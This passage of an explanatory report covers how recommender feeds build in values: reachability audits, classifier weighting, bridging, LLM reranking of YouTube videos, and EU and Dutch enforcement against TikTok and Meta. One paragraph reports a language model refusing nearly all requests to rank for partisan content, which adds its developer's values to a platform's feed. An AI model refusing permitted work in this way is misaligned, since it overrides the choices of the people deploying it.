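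A platform can protect one part of autonomy without settling which tastes are the right ones, by making sure that people can change their feeds. Akpinar, Leqi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Metrics for Auditing Black-Box Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, discuss a measure called reachability:

reachability of an item = highest probability that the system recommends it, over all permitted changes to the user's record

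An auditor could take an account with ten days of outrage in its history, change up to five of its ratings in every possible way, and record the highest probability that the system recommends a music video. A maximum of 50% would mean the user can change her recommendations by changing her ratings, while 1% would mean she has almost no way to do so, even if she now wants something else. Akpinar and colleagues also propose a measure of stability, in a different sense from Farquhar's, which tests how much one person's recommendations change when other people's data change. If the recommendations change a lot, a small, very active group could influence what everyone else sees.

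These tests separate the algorithm's behaviour from the user's tastes, which a count of topics can't do. Someone who watches only dog videos may have a narrow feed because they love dogs. But reachability can't detect a preference shift that has already happened. After ten days of outrage content, a user may still be able to get music recommendations easily but no longer want them.

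## Who chooses a feed's values, and how are they built in?

To guard against an unwelcome preference shift, somebody has to decide what to protect, and engineers have to turn that decision into numbers. In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) looked at how large companies had done this for aims such as less clickbait and healthier conversation. They call the usual method values engineering. A team names a kind of content it wants more or less of, asks people to label examples, and trains a classifier to score new items by their resemblance to the labelled ones. The ranking system then moves posts up or down according to the score.

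### From a word to a weight

Suppose a platform wants more constructive disagreement about politics in its feed. The steps below adapt a similar example from *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*.

| Step | What the team might do | The value judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Define the value | Decide that a constructive post gives reasons an opponent could answer | Whether an angry post by someone a policy has harmed can count |
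| Write questions | Ask raters whether the post gives a reason and whether it insults anyone | Who the raters are, and whose answer wins when they disagree |
| Build a classifier | Train software on the answers, or put the questions to a language model | Whether it is worse to miss a good post or promote a bad one |
| Set a weight | Add the classifier's score to predicted engagement | How much engagement to give up |
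| Test the change | Give the new ranking to a random group of users | Which outcomes matter, and how much harm to others is acceptable |
| Watch for drift | Send new posts to raters every few months and compare their answers with the scores | When the definition itself should change |

The second step can affect a post's label more than it seems to. Suppose five raters judge a post about immigration and three call it civil, but the two who object are the only immigrants in the group. A majority vote labels the post civil, an average gives it a civility score of 0.6, and a rule that gives priority to the people a post is about labels it uncivil. The classifier will learn to reproduce whichever result the team records.

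Drift often begins when people learn what the ranking rewards. For instance, they may start adding "I see your point, but" to their insults. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once decisions depend on it. A team can detect the problem only by returning to human raters or by checking whether users have become more tolerant of their opponents.

### Questions borrowed from social science

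A team can take its questions from existing research instead of inventing them. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (Jia, Lam and colleagues, 2023) starts from a political-science measure of eight antidemocratic attitudes. Jia and colleagues call a ranking goal built from an established social-science measure a "societal objective function". Piccardi and colleagues later used the same eight attitudes to rerank live X feeds.

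The researchers first had people score a prepared set of political posts by hand. The raters agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.895, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement. They then showed feeds made from these posts to 1,380 American Democrats and Republicans. Compared with an engagement ranking, moving the antidemocratic posts down reduced hostility toward the other party by 0.25 standard deviations, and replacing them reduced it by 0.20. Participants engaged about as much as before and didn't see the new rankings as a threat to free speech.

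Once the ranking had worked with human scores, the team gave the same questions to the language model GPT-4. Its scores had a correlation of 0.75 with the human ones, and a feed based on them again reduced hostility by 0.25 SD in an experiment with 558 people. This order is worth copying because, if the last experiment had failed, the researchers would have known that the model's scores were the problem. But these feeds consisted of political posts, so reranking could change far more of what people saw than it could in an ordinary feed.

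*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, such as caring, achievement and tradition. A language model scores each post from 0 to 6 on every value, and each user gives every value a weight between −1 and 1. A post that scores 6 for caring gains 6 points for a user who set that weight to 1, and loses 6 for one who set it to −1. On average, the model's scores were closer to the consensus of human raters than a single rater's were.

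The scale gives a post 0 both when a value is absent and when the post contradicts it, so a post mocking kindness gets the same caring score as a weather forecast. A user who asks for more caring will see kind posts rise, but the mocking post won't rank below the forecast.

In one experiment, 141 X users saw two rankings of posts from their own feeds and had to say which contained more of a value they held. They chose correctly in 76% of trials, when guessing would give 50%. Everyone recognised a feed ranked by concern for nature, but only 47% recognised one ranked by avoiding upsetting others. In a second experiment, with 250 people, feeds became harder to recognise as users combined more values. Ranking a feed by values can therefore make a visible difference, but neither experiment tested whether people were better off with the new feed.

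### How much engagement is a value worth?

In its simplest form, a ranking that includes a value uses this score:

score = predicted engagement + λ × value

λ (lambda) is the weight on the value. Suppose post A is a joke at the other party's expense, with predicted engagement of 0.60 and a constructiveness score of 0.10. Post B is a careful argument, with predicted engagement of 0.45 and a constructiveness score of 0.60.

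| λ | Score of A | Score of B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.45 | A |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.57 | A |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.63 | Tie |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.75 | B |

The order reverses at λ = 0.3, which is the gap in engagement (0.15) divided by the gap in value (0.50). At λ = 0.5, the company accepts a loss of up to 0.05 in predicted engagement for each gain of 0.10 in constructiveness. The effect of a given λ depends on the classifier's scale. If the classifier scored posts from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, a λ of 0.05 would produce the same ranking as 0.5 does here.

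A high λ can't compensate for a poor classifier. If the classifier wrongly gave B 0.35 for constructiveness, B would score 0.625 at λ = 0.5 and stay below A. Raising λ to 0.7 would put B first again, but it would also give more weight to the classifier's mistakes about every other post.

A value's measured effect on engagement also depends on when a company measures it. In the first month of Facebook's test without quality signals, quality appeared to reduce engagement, but over two years it increased engagement.

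### Approval from both sides

Bridging is ranking that favours content valued by people on opposing sides. It doesn't require a classifier to read the post, because the evidence comes from who approves of it. Suppose 700 liberals and 300 conservatives see two posts:

| | Liberals who approve | Conservatives who approve | Total approvals | Product of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 90% | 10% | 660 | 0.09 |
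| Post B | 55% | 55% | 550 | 0.30 |

Ranking by total approvals puts A first. A simple form of bridging multiplies the two groups' approval rates, which puts B far ahead because a post needs support from both groups to get a high product.

Cunningham and colleagues report evidence that approval from different groups tends to indicate quality. Facebook found in 2020 that comments which attracted a politically mixed audience were much better than those with a like-minded one, with less bullying and more respectful language. Twitter's Birdwatch, now called Community Notes, prioritizes corrections that people from both sides of a dispute find helpful, and the company's researchers found that these notes also did better at correcting false information.

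Somebody still has to choose which divide the feed should bridge. Bridging between two parties does not protect a religious minority that both dislike. It can also rank a true statement low because one side rejects it, which is a serious drawback during an epidemic or a disputed election.

In a 2026 experiment, the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* compared bridging with a ranking designed for accuracy. First, 500 Americans voted on 72 short posts about six political and social topics. Another 1,000 then stated their beliefs before and after seeing a feed of three of the posts. Bridging brought liberals and conservatives closer together in some cases. The accuracy ranking, called "intelligence", chose posts expected to improve the group's collective judgement. It made factual beliefs more accurate than random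 or engagement ranking did. Feeds of posts that the participant's own side had approved led to the most polarized and least accurate beliefs, yet participants rated these feeds as more insightful.

That last finding is a problem for any platform that relies on surveys, because asking people whether a post was insightful would have favoured the feed that misled them. But the experiment measured beliefs straight after three posts, so it can't show whether the differences would last or add up over months. An accuracy ranking also needs a way to tell which beliefs are accurate. That may be possible for forecasts, which can be checked against later events, but not for questions such as how much influence religion ought to have.

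### Giving the instructions to a language model

Engineers can describe what they want in ordinary language and have a model reorder the list, instead of training one classifier per value. Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) tried this with YouTube in *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*. They used 9,848 short stretches of real viewing history from 97 Americans, each paired with 30 videos that YouTube had recommended to a bot with the same history. They gave three language models two different prompts. One was to rank the videos only by how well they matched the person's recent viewing. The other kept that goal but added instructions to broaden the range of topics and political views and to move conspiratorial or extreme videos down.

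The table gives the chance that an extreme or conspiratorial video ranked above one that was neither, for people who had been watching right-leaning videos. A figure of 0.50 means the ranking favours neither kind.

| Ranking | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.6 Sol | Qwen3.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the viewer's history | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Match the history, with added values | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.29 |

YouTube's own order scored 0.48. Two of the three models therefore promoted extreme videos when asked only to personalise, and adding a few sentences to the prompt reversed this. The added sentences removed most of the models' improvement in relevance, so their lists were about as close to what people watched next as YouTube's, or slightly closer. YouTube doesn't try to maximise that kind of similarity, so the result doesn't show how much viewing the company would lose. The second prompt also did not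 produce detectably more political variety than YouTube's order.

The results depend on what counts as extreme, and two trained assistants agreed only moderately about that (a kappa of 0.44, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The labelling prompt flagged 88% of the videos that people had judged problematic, but 38% of all the videos it flagged were acceptable by the same standard. A platform that used it to demote videos would penalise many legitimate creators.

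Language models can also add values that the platform didn't choose. When the researchers tested a prompt that asked for partisan content, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 590 of 600 requests. Its developer's rules may also explain why it didn't promote extreme videos under the first prompt, though outsiders can't check this. A platform that rents a language model gives the model's developer some influence over the feed, and that influence could change with the next version.

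### Matching a target mix

Some values belong to a whole selection and can't be scored one post at a time. An editor may have nothing against any particular celebrity story but still want readers to see more news overall. Kruse, Lindskow and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift*, propose a method called NAILS for this purpose. It multiplies each article's predicted appeal by a factor for its category:

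factor = target share of the category ÷ share the current system would give it

For each reader, the method then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose the current system gives 20% of its recommendations to news, 40% to entertainment and 40% to sport, and the editors want 40%, 20% and 40%. The factors are 2 for news, 0.5 for entertainment and 1 for sport. For a sports fan choosing among three articles, the method gives:

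| Article | Original probability | Fully adjusted | Halfway (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| Entertainment | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| Sport | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Here λ sets the mix of old and new probabilities, from 0 for no change to 1 for full adjustment. News overtakes entertainment once λ passes 0.5, but sport, the reader's main interest, stays first. The method is easy to try because the system doesn't need retraining.

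Kruse and colleagues tested NAILS on records from the Danish newspaper *Ekstra Bladet*. When the target was the mix of articles that editors had made available, the adjusted ranking predicted readers' clicks slightly better than the original. When the target was an equal share for every category, predictions got worse. An older method, CaliRec, came much closer to the target within individual readers' lists, but NAILS matched the editors' mix better across all readers. Because the tests used logged data, how readers would respond to the new selection over time is still unknown. An equal target also reflects a value judgment, since it gives music as much space as news.

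### When the weight works and the aim fails

The sleep-reminder campaign that Luo and colleagues studied shows what can go wrong even when a team identifies the right content perfectly. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling people to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform added a fixed bonus to these videos' scores until a user had been shown one, so the bonus could place at most one reminder among the roughly 400 videos in a user's daily feed. The bonus worked as a ranking change, since 18% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the comparison group.

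Late-night use rose anyway, and eight weeks later it was still 3.6% higher. Over those weeks, games also took up a 3.9% larger share of recommendations than in the comparison group, while the share for books fell by 2.4% and civic news by about 1%. Nobody had chosen to shift recommendations from books to games. The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm had learned from people's responses to the videos. A platform could test this by leaving those responses out of the training data for a random half of the users who saw a reminder.

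The mistake was assuming that a video about sleep would make people sleep. A classifier can't detect that kind of error because it only identifies content. To detect it, a team has to measure the outcome it cares about, keep measuring after the campaign ends, and record what happens to content it never meant to affect. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge measured outcomes and found that rankings designed to reduce hostility could also make people's experience worse.

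### The company and its critics

Companies have a strong practical claim to choose a feed's values because they have the data and can run the tests, and somebody must set the weights before the feed has users. A single team can also see when a change meant to help creators has made the feed worse for children, while separate outside groups might miss this.

The main objection is that nobody chose these people to decide a feed's values. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues point out that companies tend to fix problems one at a time, after designers notice them. Problems that affect designers and their friends get attention first, and designers' own moral views shape the solutions. Revenue also limits which solutions a company will consider. In *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, DiResta and Kramer (2026) note that Meta had said for years that making its apps much safer would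 break them, then agreed to a set of new features for teenagers when the attorneys general of nearly all the states confronted it. The agreement is a reason to be sceptical when a company calls a change impossible, though it doesn't prove that the changes were cheap.

### Controls that few people touch

Letting people choose their own feed's values avoids imposing one set on everyone. People differ even about misinformation. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite research in which some users wanted to avoid it entirely, while others wanted to know what their relatives were reading so they could discuss it with them.

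But most people leave the controls alone. According to Cunningham and colleagues, between 1% and 10% of Twitter users had opted out of the ranked feed by 2022, and Facebook found that people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. Low use doesn't prove that people are satisfied. According to internal Meta documents, young users found it "overwhelming" to change their notification settings, and the civil-rights group Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025) complained that Meta made its non-algorithmic feed hard to find and impossible to set as the default.

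Design makes a large difference. One platform raised participation as much as tenfold by making its controls more prominent.

Platforms have recently made their controls more direct. Leech (2026) reported in *How to train your algorithm* that in December 2025 Instagram began showing American users the topics its Reels feed had selected for them and letting them edit the list. By June 2026 the tool covered the main feed, and Threads let people privately request more or less of a topic for up to a week, according to NDTV's *Your Social Media Feed Is About To Change Forever. Here's How*. These tools mostly concern topics, which aren't the same as values. A user can easily ask for less football, but a wish to see arguments that might change their mind doesn't correspond to any topic.

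Language models could let people ask for such things in their own words, though they may not want to. In *PILOT* (2025), a small study of tools for designing feeds, nine of ten participants used buttons on individual posts, but only four wrote a request. The others didn't, mainly because the other controls had already given them what they wanted. One participant wanted about 10% of the algorithm to ignore them, so that the feed could still surprise them. It is also hard to judge controls by how much people like them, since *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* cites an experiment in which controls with random effects still made users more satisfied.

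Users can also choose a curator instead of adjusting the weights themselves. Bluesky lets outsiders build feeds, and *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) reports that tens of thousands of custom feeds are now available, some with tens of thousands of users. MySky, one of the newer feeds, lets people inspect and change how it ranks their posts. *Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser extension for X with 78 values that people can install separately or combine. Someone who trusts a science magazine or a church could use its ranking without understanding the weights.

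The strongest objection to individual choice is that feeds affect other people. A person who chooses to see only attacks on an ethnic group may enjoy the result, but members of that group bear the consequences of what the person learns. The feed that Milli and colleagues simulated suggests that people may also choose to leave out their political opponents, which could satisfy each user but make it harder for citizens to understand one another.

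### Juries, experts and ministers

A sample of the public could deliberate and decide matters that affect everyone. Proposals include citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen people hear and discuss evidence before making recommendations, and "digital juries" of users who decide particular cases. Members have time to learn about the trade-offs and, unlike a company's managers, have no revenue target to meet.

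The most concrete example comes from a service that uses volunteers to deliver surplus food. Drivers, donors, recipients and staff each helped build a model of their own preferences about who should get a delivery. The system then combined the models' rankings by giving each option points for its place in each one. The researchers reported a better distribution of food, and people thought the new system fairer than the old one. But the service was small and its participants shared a purpose. On a global platform, an assembly of 150 people would have, on average, less than one member from a group that makes up one in 200 users. Whoever chose the assembly's questions would also have much of the power.

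Experts can contribute definitions that have held up over years of testing, such as the measure of antidemocratic attitudes. Doctors know more than most users about which dieting advice is dangerous, and editors at Sweden's public broadcaster already rate stories for importance and public-service value so that software can rank them. This expertise is a good reason to trust experts on whether a post supports political violence, but it gives them no special authority to decide how much enjoyment other people should give up to see fewer such posts.

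Elected governments have a better claim to make that kind of choice on the public's behalf, since voters can remove them. They can also bind every company at once. A platform that gives up engagement on its own may lose users to a rival, which is why the Copenhagen researchers suggest that regulation may be necessary. But a government has an interest in what people read about it, and Jahanbakhsh and colleagues warn that states could use value-based ranking to force values on their populations. One of their 19 values is "societal security", meaning safety and stability in society, and a minister who could raise its weight might bury reports of a protest without banning any posts.

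These claims conflict less if different people control different steps. Social scientists could write the questions, and users could set the weights for matters that mainly affect themselves, such as novelty or humour. An assembly could recommend limits on harm to others, a legislature could adopt them in public, and the company could run the tests and publish the results. Someone must still choose the default settings. If 5% of users change their settings, the defaults determine what the other 95% get.

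## What does European law require platforms to measure?

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets companies choose what their feeds promote but makes them responsible for some of the consequences. It imposes duties on all but the smallest online platforms. The strictest apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces those itself. The companies that run these services must look for systemic risks, meaning serious risks that arise from a service's design or use. These include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, children and people's physical or mental well-being.

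### Duties without a target score

Six articles of the Act bear most directly on ranking:

| Article | Who it covers | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Online platforms | Explain the main parameters of its recommender, and let users switch easily between any ranking options it offers |
| 34 | Very large platforms | Assess systemic risks every year, including how the recommender's design affects them |
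| 35 | Very large platforms | Reduce those risks with "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures |
| 37 | Very large platforms | Pay for an independent audit every year |
| 38 | Very large platforms | Offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling |
| 40 | Very large platforms | Give data to regulators, and to researchers who study systemic risks |

Article 27 requires a company to name the most important criteria and explain why some count for more than others. X published its weights, but Article 27 doesn't require that. Article 38 requires an option that doesn't use profiling, meaning the use of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. A chronological feed therefore satisfies Article 38, and a list of popular videos that is the same for everyone probably would too.

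None of these articles sets a target score, such as a maximum share of dieting videos or a minimum level of user well-being. Each company therefore first decides for itself how much risk is acceptable, and its auditor has no outside figure to compare the result with. But a fixed limit of, say, five dieting videos an hour would mean little to a music service, and a video app might tune its feed to show exactly five.

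### Addictive design at TikTok and Meta

The European Commission issued three preliminary findings in 2026 about how feeds hold people's attention. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), published on 6 February, concerns infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. The Commission thought TikTok had ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It also said that users could easily dismiss the screen-time reminders and that the parental controls took parents time and skill to use. It wanted TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, add effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", according to Computer Weekly.

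On 10 July the Commission reached similar conclusions about Facebook and Instagram. Duffy reports in *Facebook and Instagram’s ‘addictive design’ may violate European law, EU Commission finds* that the Commission wanted Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented". Meta replied that the findings overlooked its Teen Accounts, which let parents block Instagram at night and cap daily use at 15 minutes. A month earlier, researchers at New York University and Northeastern University had reported that 66% of Instagram's youth safety tools either didn't work or were too hard for a young person to find. They also criticised Instagram's time reminders as easy to dismiss. Meta answered that the reminders worked as intended, because they left the decision to the young person unless a parent had set a strict limit.

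That reply shows that a safeguard's success depends on its purpose. If a teenager reads a reminder and keeps using the platform, the reminder has worked if it was meant to inform, but not if it was meant to prevent compulsive use.

Night-time use is also ambiguous evidence. A company running an A/B test might count an extra half hour at 1 a.m. as a success, while the Commission treats it as a warning sign. But some teenagers open the app at 1 a.m. because they can't sleep. A platform could find out how much its design contributes to poor sleep by giving a random group of users a compulsory break at midnight and comparing their sleep with everyone else's. Such measures need testing before a regulator relies on them, since the sleep-reminder campaign on another short-video platform increased late-night use.

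Lawyers also dispute how far the Commission can go in prescribing a design. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) describes the legal basis of the July finding as contestable and the decision as mainly strategic and symbolic. The Act lists testing and adapting recommender systems among the measures a company may need to take. But it doesn't ban infinite scroll, so the Commission would have to show why a less drastic measure wouldn't be effective.

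In a separate finding in July, the European Commission said that TikTok should stop recommending minors' videos to other users through the For You feed.

### When watching outweighs "not interested"

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, of 6 November 2026, describes a "rabbit hole effect" in the feed's ranking: the more a user interacts with one type of video, the more the feed recommends similar ones, even when they concern sadness, isolation or body image.

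TikTok already has safeguards against this. Users can press "not interested", and a system the company calls dispersion is supposed to break up runs of similar videos. The Commission considers both ineffective. According to the technology-law society SCL, the Commission objects to the button because TikTok's algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to a user's explicit choice to see less of something. Officials told journalists that the button stops working after a while and that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, according to Martin (2026) in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*.

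Researchers could test the claim about viewing time with automated accounts that all start with the same history. Half the accounts would watch every dieting video to the end and half would skip them. Within each half, some would press "not interested" and others wouldn't. With invented results, the share of dieting videos in the next 100 recommendations might be:

| | Skips dieting videos | Watches them to the end |
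|---|---|---|
| Never presses "not interested" | 10% | 40% |
| Presses "not interested" | 6% | 36% |

In this example, watching raises the share of dieting videos by 30 percentage points, while pressing the button lowers it by only 4. Someone who asks for fewer dieting videos but can't stop watching them gets nearly as many as someone who never asked.

The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. This would help the person in the bottom right cell. It would do less for the woman with an eating disorder who likes dieting videos and never presses "not interested", because an algorithm that followed her explicit choices would also show her more of them. She would need a limit on repetition that applied whatever she chose.

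"Explicit preferences" also needs a definition. The Commission includes likes among the engagement signals that create rabbit holes, but liking a video is a more deliberate choice than watching it for a long time. Few people use controls, so without viewing time TikTok would have little information about most users unless it surveyed them, and surveys have their own problems.

TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said its users have direct and intuitive control, according to Engadget's *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules*.

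### From a preliminary finding to a fine

TikTok can now examine the Commission's file and reply in writing. The Commission will consult the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators. If the Commission confirms its view, it can adopt a non-compliance decision and impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The amount depends on the nature, seriousness, recurrence and duration of the breach. For Meta, a 6% fine could exceed $12 billion. TikTok and its parent company don't publish their global revenue.

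Stroebele Romero's *EU-Kommission hält TikTok-Feed für schädlich* (2026) notes that these proceedings have no fixed deadlines and that the Commission says it wants a solution rather than a penalty. In December 2025 the Commission ended a case about TikTok's advertising by accepting binding commitments from the company. By November 2026 it had accused TikTok of breaching EU rules five times without fining it, according to Világgazdaság's *Nyúlüregbe ránt a TikTok* (2026). X received the first fine under the Act, €120 million, in December 2025.

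In September 2026, the Commission also proposed the KIDS Act, which would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Officials told journalists that the TikTok investigation directly inspired this rule. The rule's effect would depend heavily on the word "solely". If a company used the formula that adds λ × value to predicted engagement and set λ to 0.001, it would not be relying solely on engagement, but children would see almost the same feed as before.

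### How far is the evidence causal?

The Commission doesn't have to prove that TikTok made anyone ill. Under Article 34 it has to show that the company assessed a risk inadequately, and under Article 35 that its safeguards fell short. Both arguments still rest on causal claims:

- Watching one type of video makes the feed recommend more of it.
- TikTok's safeguards don't do enough to interrupt the repetition.
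- The repetition damages some viewers' mental health.

Martin reports that investigators obtained TikTok's internal documents and data and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They deliberately chose videos that were legal and complied with TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips. One official said the tests hadn't required access to the exact algorithm. That is plausible for the claims about recommendations and safeguards, because investigators can change what an account does and observe how its feed changes. The Commission keeps its specific testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them. Outside researchers can't repeat the tests, although TikTok can challenge the evidence in the file.

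The claim about mental health needs evidence from people. Psychiatrists can judge whether a series of videos might worsen an eating disorder, but to measure how often it does, researchers would have to compare similar people who saw different feeds. The Facebook and Instagram deactivation experiments can't settle this because they tested the effect of leaving a whole platform, not of repetition within a feed. An official quoted by Világgazdaság said the investigation focused on mental health rather than radicalisation because the evidence was strongest there.

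Average effects can also hide the harm the Commission is worried about. Suppose repeated dieting videos worsen the mental health of 2% of users by 0.5 SD and don't affect anyone else. The average effect is 0.01 SD, which most experiments would miss. Researchers would need to identify vulnerable users before the experiment and analyse them separately.

The findings were still preliminary in December 2026. That month, Clubic's *TikTok recommande des vidéos de looksmaxxing qui vantent des méthodes extrêmes* reported a new test of TikTok by the non-profit CCDH. Looksmaxxing is an online subculture in which young men try to perfect their appearance, sometimes with steroids or by hitting their own facial bones. CCDH opened six accounts in the names of 13-year-old boys, two each in the United States, the United Kingdom and Ireland. For an hour, it used the accounts to scroll and like videos about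 appearance, looksmaxxing or self-harm. It then used them to run ten searches for looksmaxxing and follow people who post about it. In the next hour, TikTok recommended 19 times as many videos related to suicide and self-harm as before.

TikTok objected that accounts built to watch only looksmaxxing don't behave like real teenagers. This is a fair criticism if the figures are meant to estimate what a typical boy sees, but a vulnerable boy might behave much as these accounts did. The test provides less evidence about the effect of viewing time, because the accounts also searched for looksmaxxing and followed its creators. Those are explicit choices, so a feed based on explicit preferences might have recommended many of the same videos.

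### What would count as effective?

Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, proposes judging safeguards against rabbit holes by whether they reduce how often, and for how long, people receive recommendations that are harmful because they are repetitive. TikTok's 2025 risk assessment doesn't provide that evidence. The company rated its "Online Engagement Risks" as medium-high before safeguards and medium afterwards, basing the lower rating partly on how many videos it had removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion applies to videos that TikTok allows, so counting removals doesn't measure whether a user still gets five sad videos in a row. Isola adds that TikTok doesn't say how much repetition it tolerates, and that it reports how many people use its tools instead of how the tools affect them.

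A platform could offer several kinds of evidence that a safeguard is effective:

| Evidence | What it could establish | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people who use a control | People can find it | Whether it changes their feeds |
| Runs of similar videos, with and without the safeguard | The safeguard reduces repetition | Whether anyone is better off |
| Sleep, mood or symptoms, with and without the safeguard | The safeguard protects people | Harm that appears after the test ends |

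TikTok has had the kind of comparison group that the last two rows require. According to a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review, which Martin cites, the company withheld from about 10% of its users design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. That group included Chase Nasca, who was 16 when he died by suicide in February 2022. His feed had shown him many videos about sadness and suicide. We can't know whether the changes would have saved him. Comparing the whole control group with other users could show whether the changes reduced repeated exposure to harmful subjects, if TikTok assigned people at random.

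The case also shows why regulators can't simply demand a control group for every safeguard. Once a company has good reason to believe that a measure protects children, it is hard to justify withholding it from millions of them to get a better estimate. A test would also need far fewer people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 SD, researchers need survey answers from about 6,300 people in each group, or about 39,000 for a difference of 0.02 SD. By contrast, 10% of a service with a billion users is 100 million people.

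A company could limit the risk further by testing two versions of a safeguard, such as allowing at most one or at most three similar videos in a row. Nobody would go without protection, and the company would learn whether the stricter limit helped. An independent board could stop the test if one group did clearly worse, as happens in medical trials.

### A choice the app has to remember

Courts can enforce the Act too. In 2025 the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram returned people to the profiled feed whenever they reopened the app or moved between its sections. The Amsterdam District Court ruled on 2 October that this breached Articles 27 and 38. The judges held that moving to another section isn't a decision to go back to profiling, and that having to choose repeatedly causes "choice fatigue" (Fabbri, 2026, *Ineffective by design*). They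 ordered Meta to remember Dutch users' choices and make the option without profiling easy to reach. Meta would owe €100,000 for each day it failed to comply, up to €5 million.

Meta said the changes would take at least six to twelve months. A court suspended the order until the end of December. Meta introduced the changes for most Dutch users on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling.

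In *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom*, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the orders on 10 March 2026 and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, which Meta would reach after 100 days. The judgment supports the lower court's reading of the Act less than it appears to, because Meta had withdrawn its objections to that reading before the hearing, saying it would pursue them in separate proceedings. The appeal was therefore mainly about urgency and penalties. In May, Bits of Freedom said that Meta had taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will check whether the lower courts applied the law correctly.

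The appeal judges also decided that an option is "directly and easily accessible" when people reach it through a small downward arrow beside the words "For You", because the arrow is a common symbol for a menu. Asking a few hundred users to find the other feed and recording how many succeeded would have given better evidence.

Even checking compliance with this order was difficult. Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) describes months of repeated testing. Meta introduced the changes in phases and showed different versions of the interface to different users, so the testers couldn't easily tell an experiment from a bug or a refusal to comply. In August they concluded that Meta now appeared to be following all the orders.

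The court required Meta to offer a lasting choice, but it didn't require anyone to measure how many people would use it. Fabbri ends by asking whether people will use it. An official quoted by Világgazdaság said that only 0.2% of TikTok users choose the feed without personalisation. In August 2025, the Commission sought contractors to study how often people use such options.

Meta's slow rollout could help answer the question, because about 4% of Facebook and Instagram users kept the old interface until at least mid-March 2026. If Meta chose them at random, researchers could compare them with users who had the new interface. If 3% of people with the new interface used the feed without profiling, compared with 1% of those with the old one, the lasting choice would have led an additional 2% of users to use that feed. An effect on well-being would be much harder to detect, because it would mostly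 come from that 2%.

### What can researchers ask for?

Article 40 lets researchers request information that is publicly accessible on a platform, such as posts and view counts. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request internal data to study systemic risks or the measures against them. The Commission's detailed rules for internal data took effect in October 2025 and include A/B test results as an example of what researchers may request.

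Public view counts can't show whether people are going down rabbit holes. Suppose a thousand dieting videos have a million views each. Those billion views could come from 100 million people who each saw ten videos, or from one million people who each saw all thousand. To tell these cases apart, researchers need internal records of what each person saw.

In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok, Facebook and Instagram weren't giving researchers adequate access to public data. Two months later it fined X, partly for obstructing such access. The finding against TikTok had not led to a fine by November 2026.

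Even with better access, researchers couldn't make a platform run an experiment, because Article 40 entitles them only to data. A company that never tested a safeguard has no results to hand over, and it may prefer not to test if a bad result could later support a fine. The Commission's demand that TikTok regularly test its algorithm could weaken the incentive to avoid testing. For that to work, the Commission would have to specify a comparison group and an outcome other than how much people use the app.

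## What must be proved about feeds in American courts?

An American who sues a platform over an illness has to prove that the platform helped to cause it, whereas the European Commission can fine TikTok without proving that its feed made anyone ill. The American plaintiff must prove both general causation, meaning that the design can cause such harm, and specific causation, meaning that it did so in the plaintiff's case. The plaintiff must persuade a jury that each is more likely than not.

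### From an average to one person

An experiment reports an average over many people, so it is mainly evidence of general causation. Suppose researchers randomly give 1,000 teenagers an app with infinite scroll and another 1,000 the same app without it, then count how many become depressed. These are two possible results:

| | Depressed with infinite scroll | Depressed without it | Extra cases | Extra cases as a share of all cases with infinite scroll |
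|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller effect | 130 | 100 | 30 | 23% |
| Larger effect | 250 | 100 | 150 | 60% |

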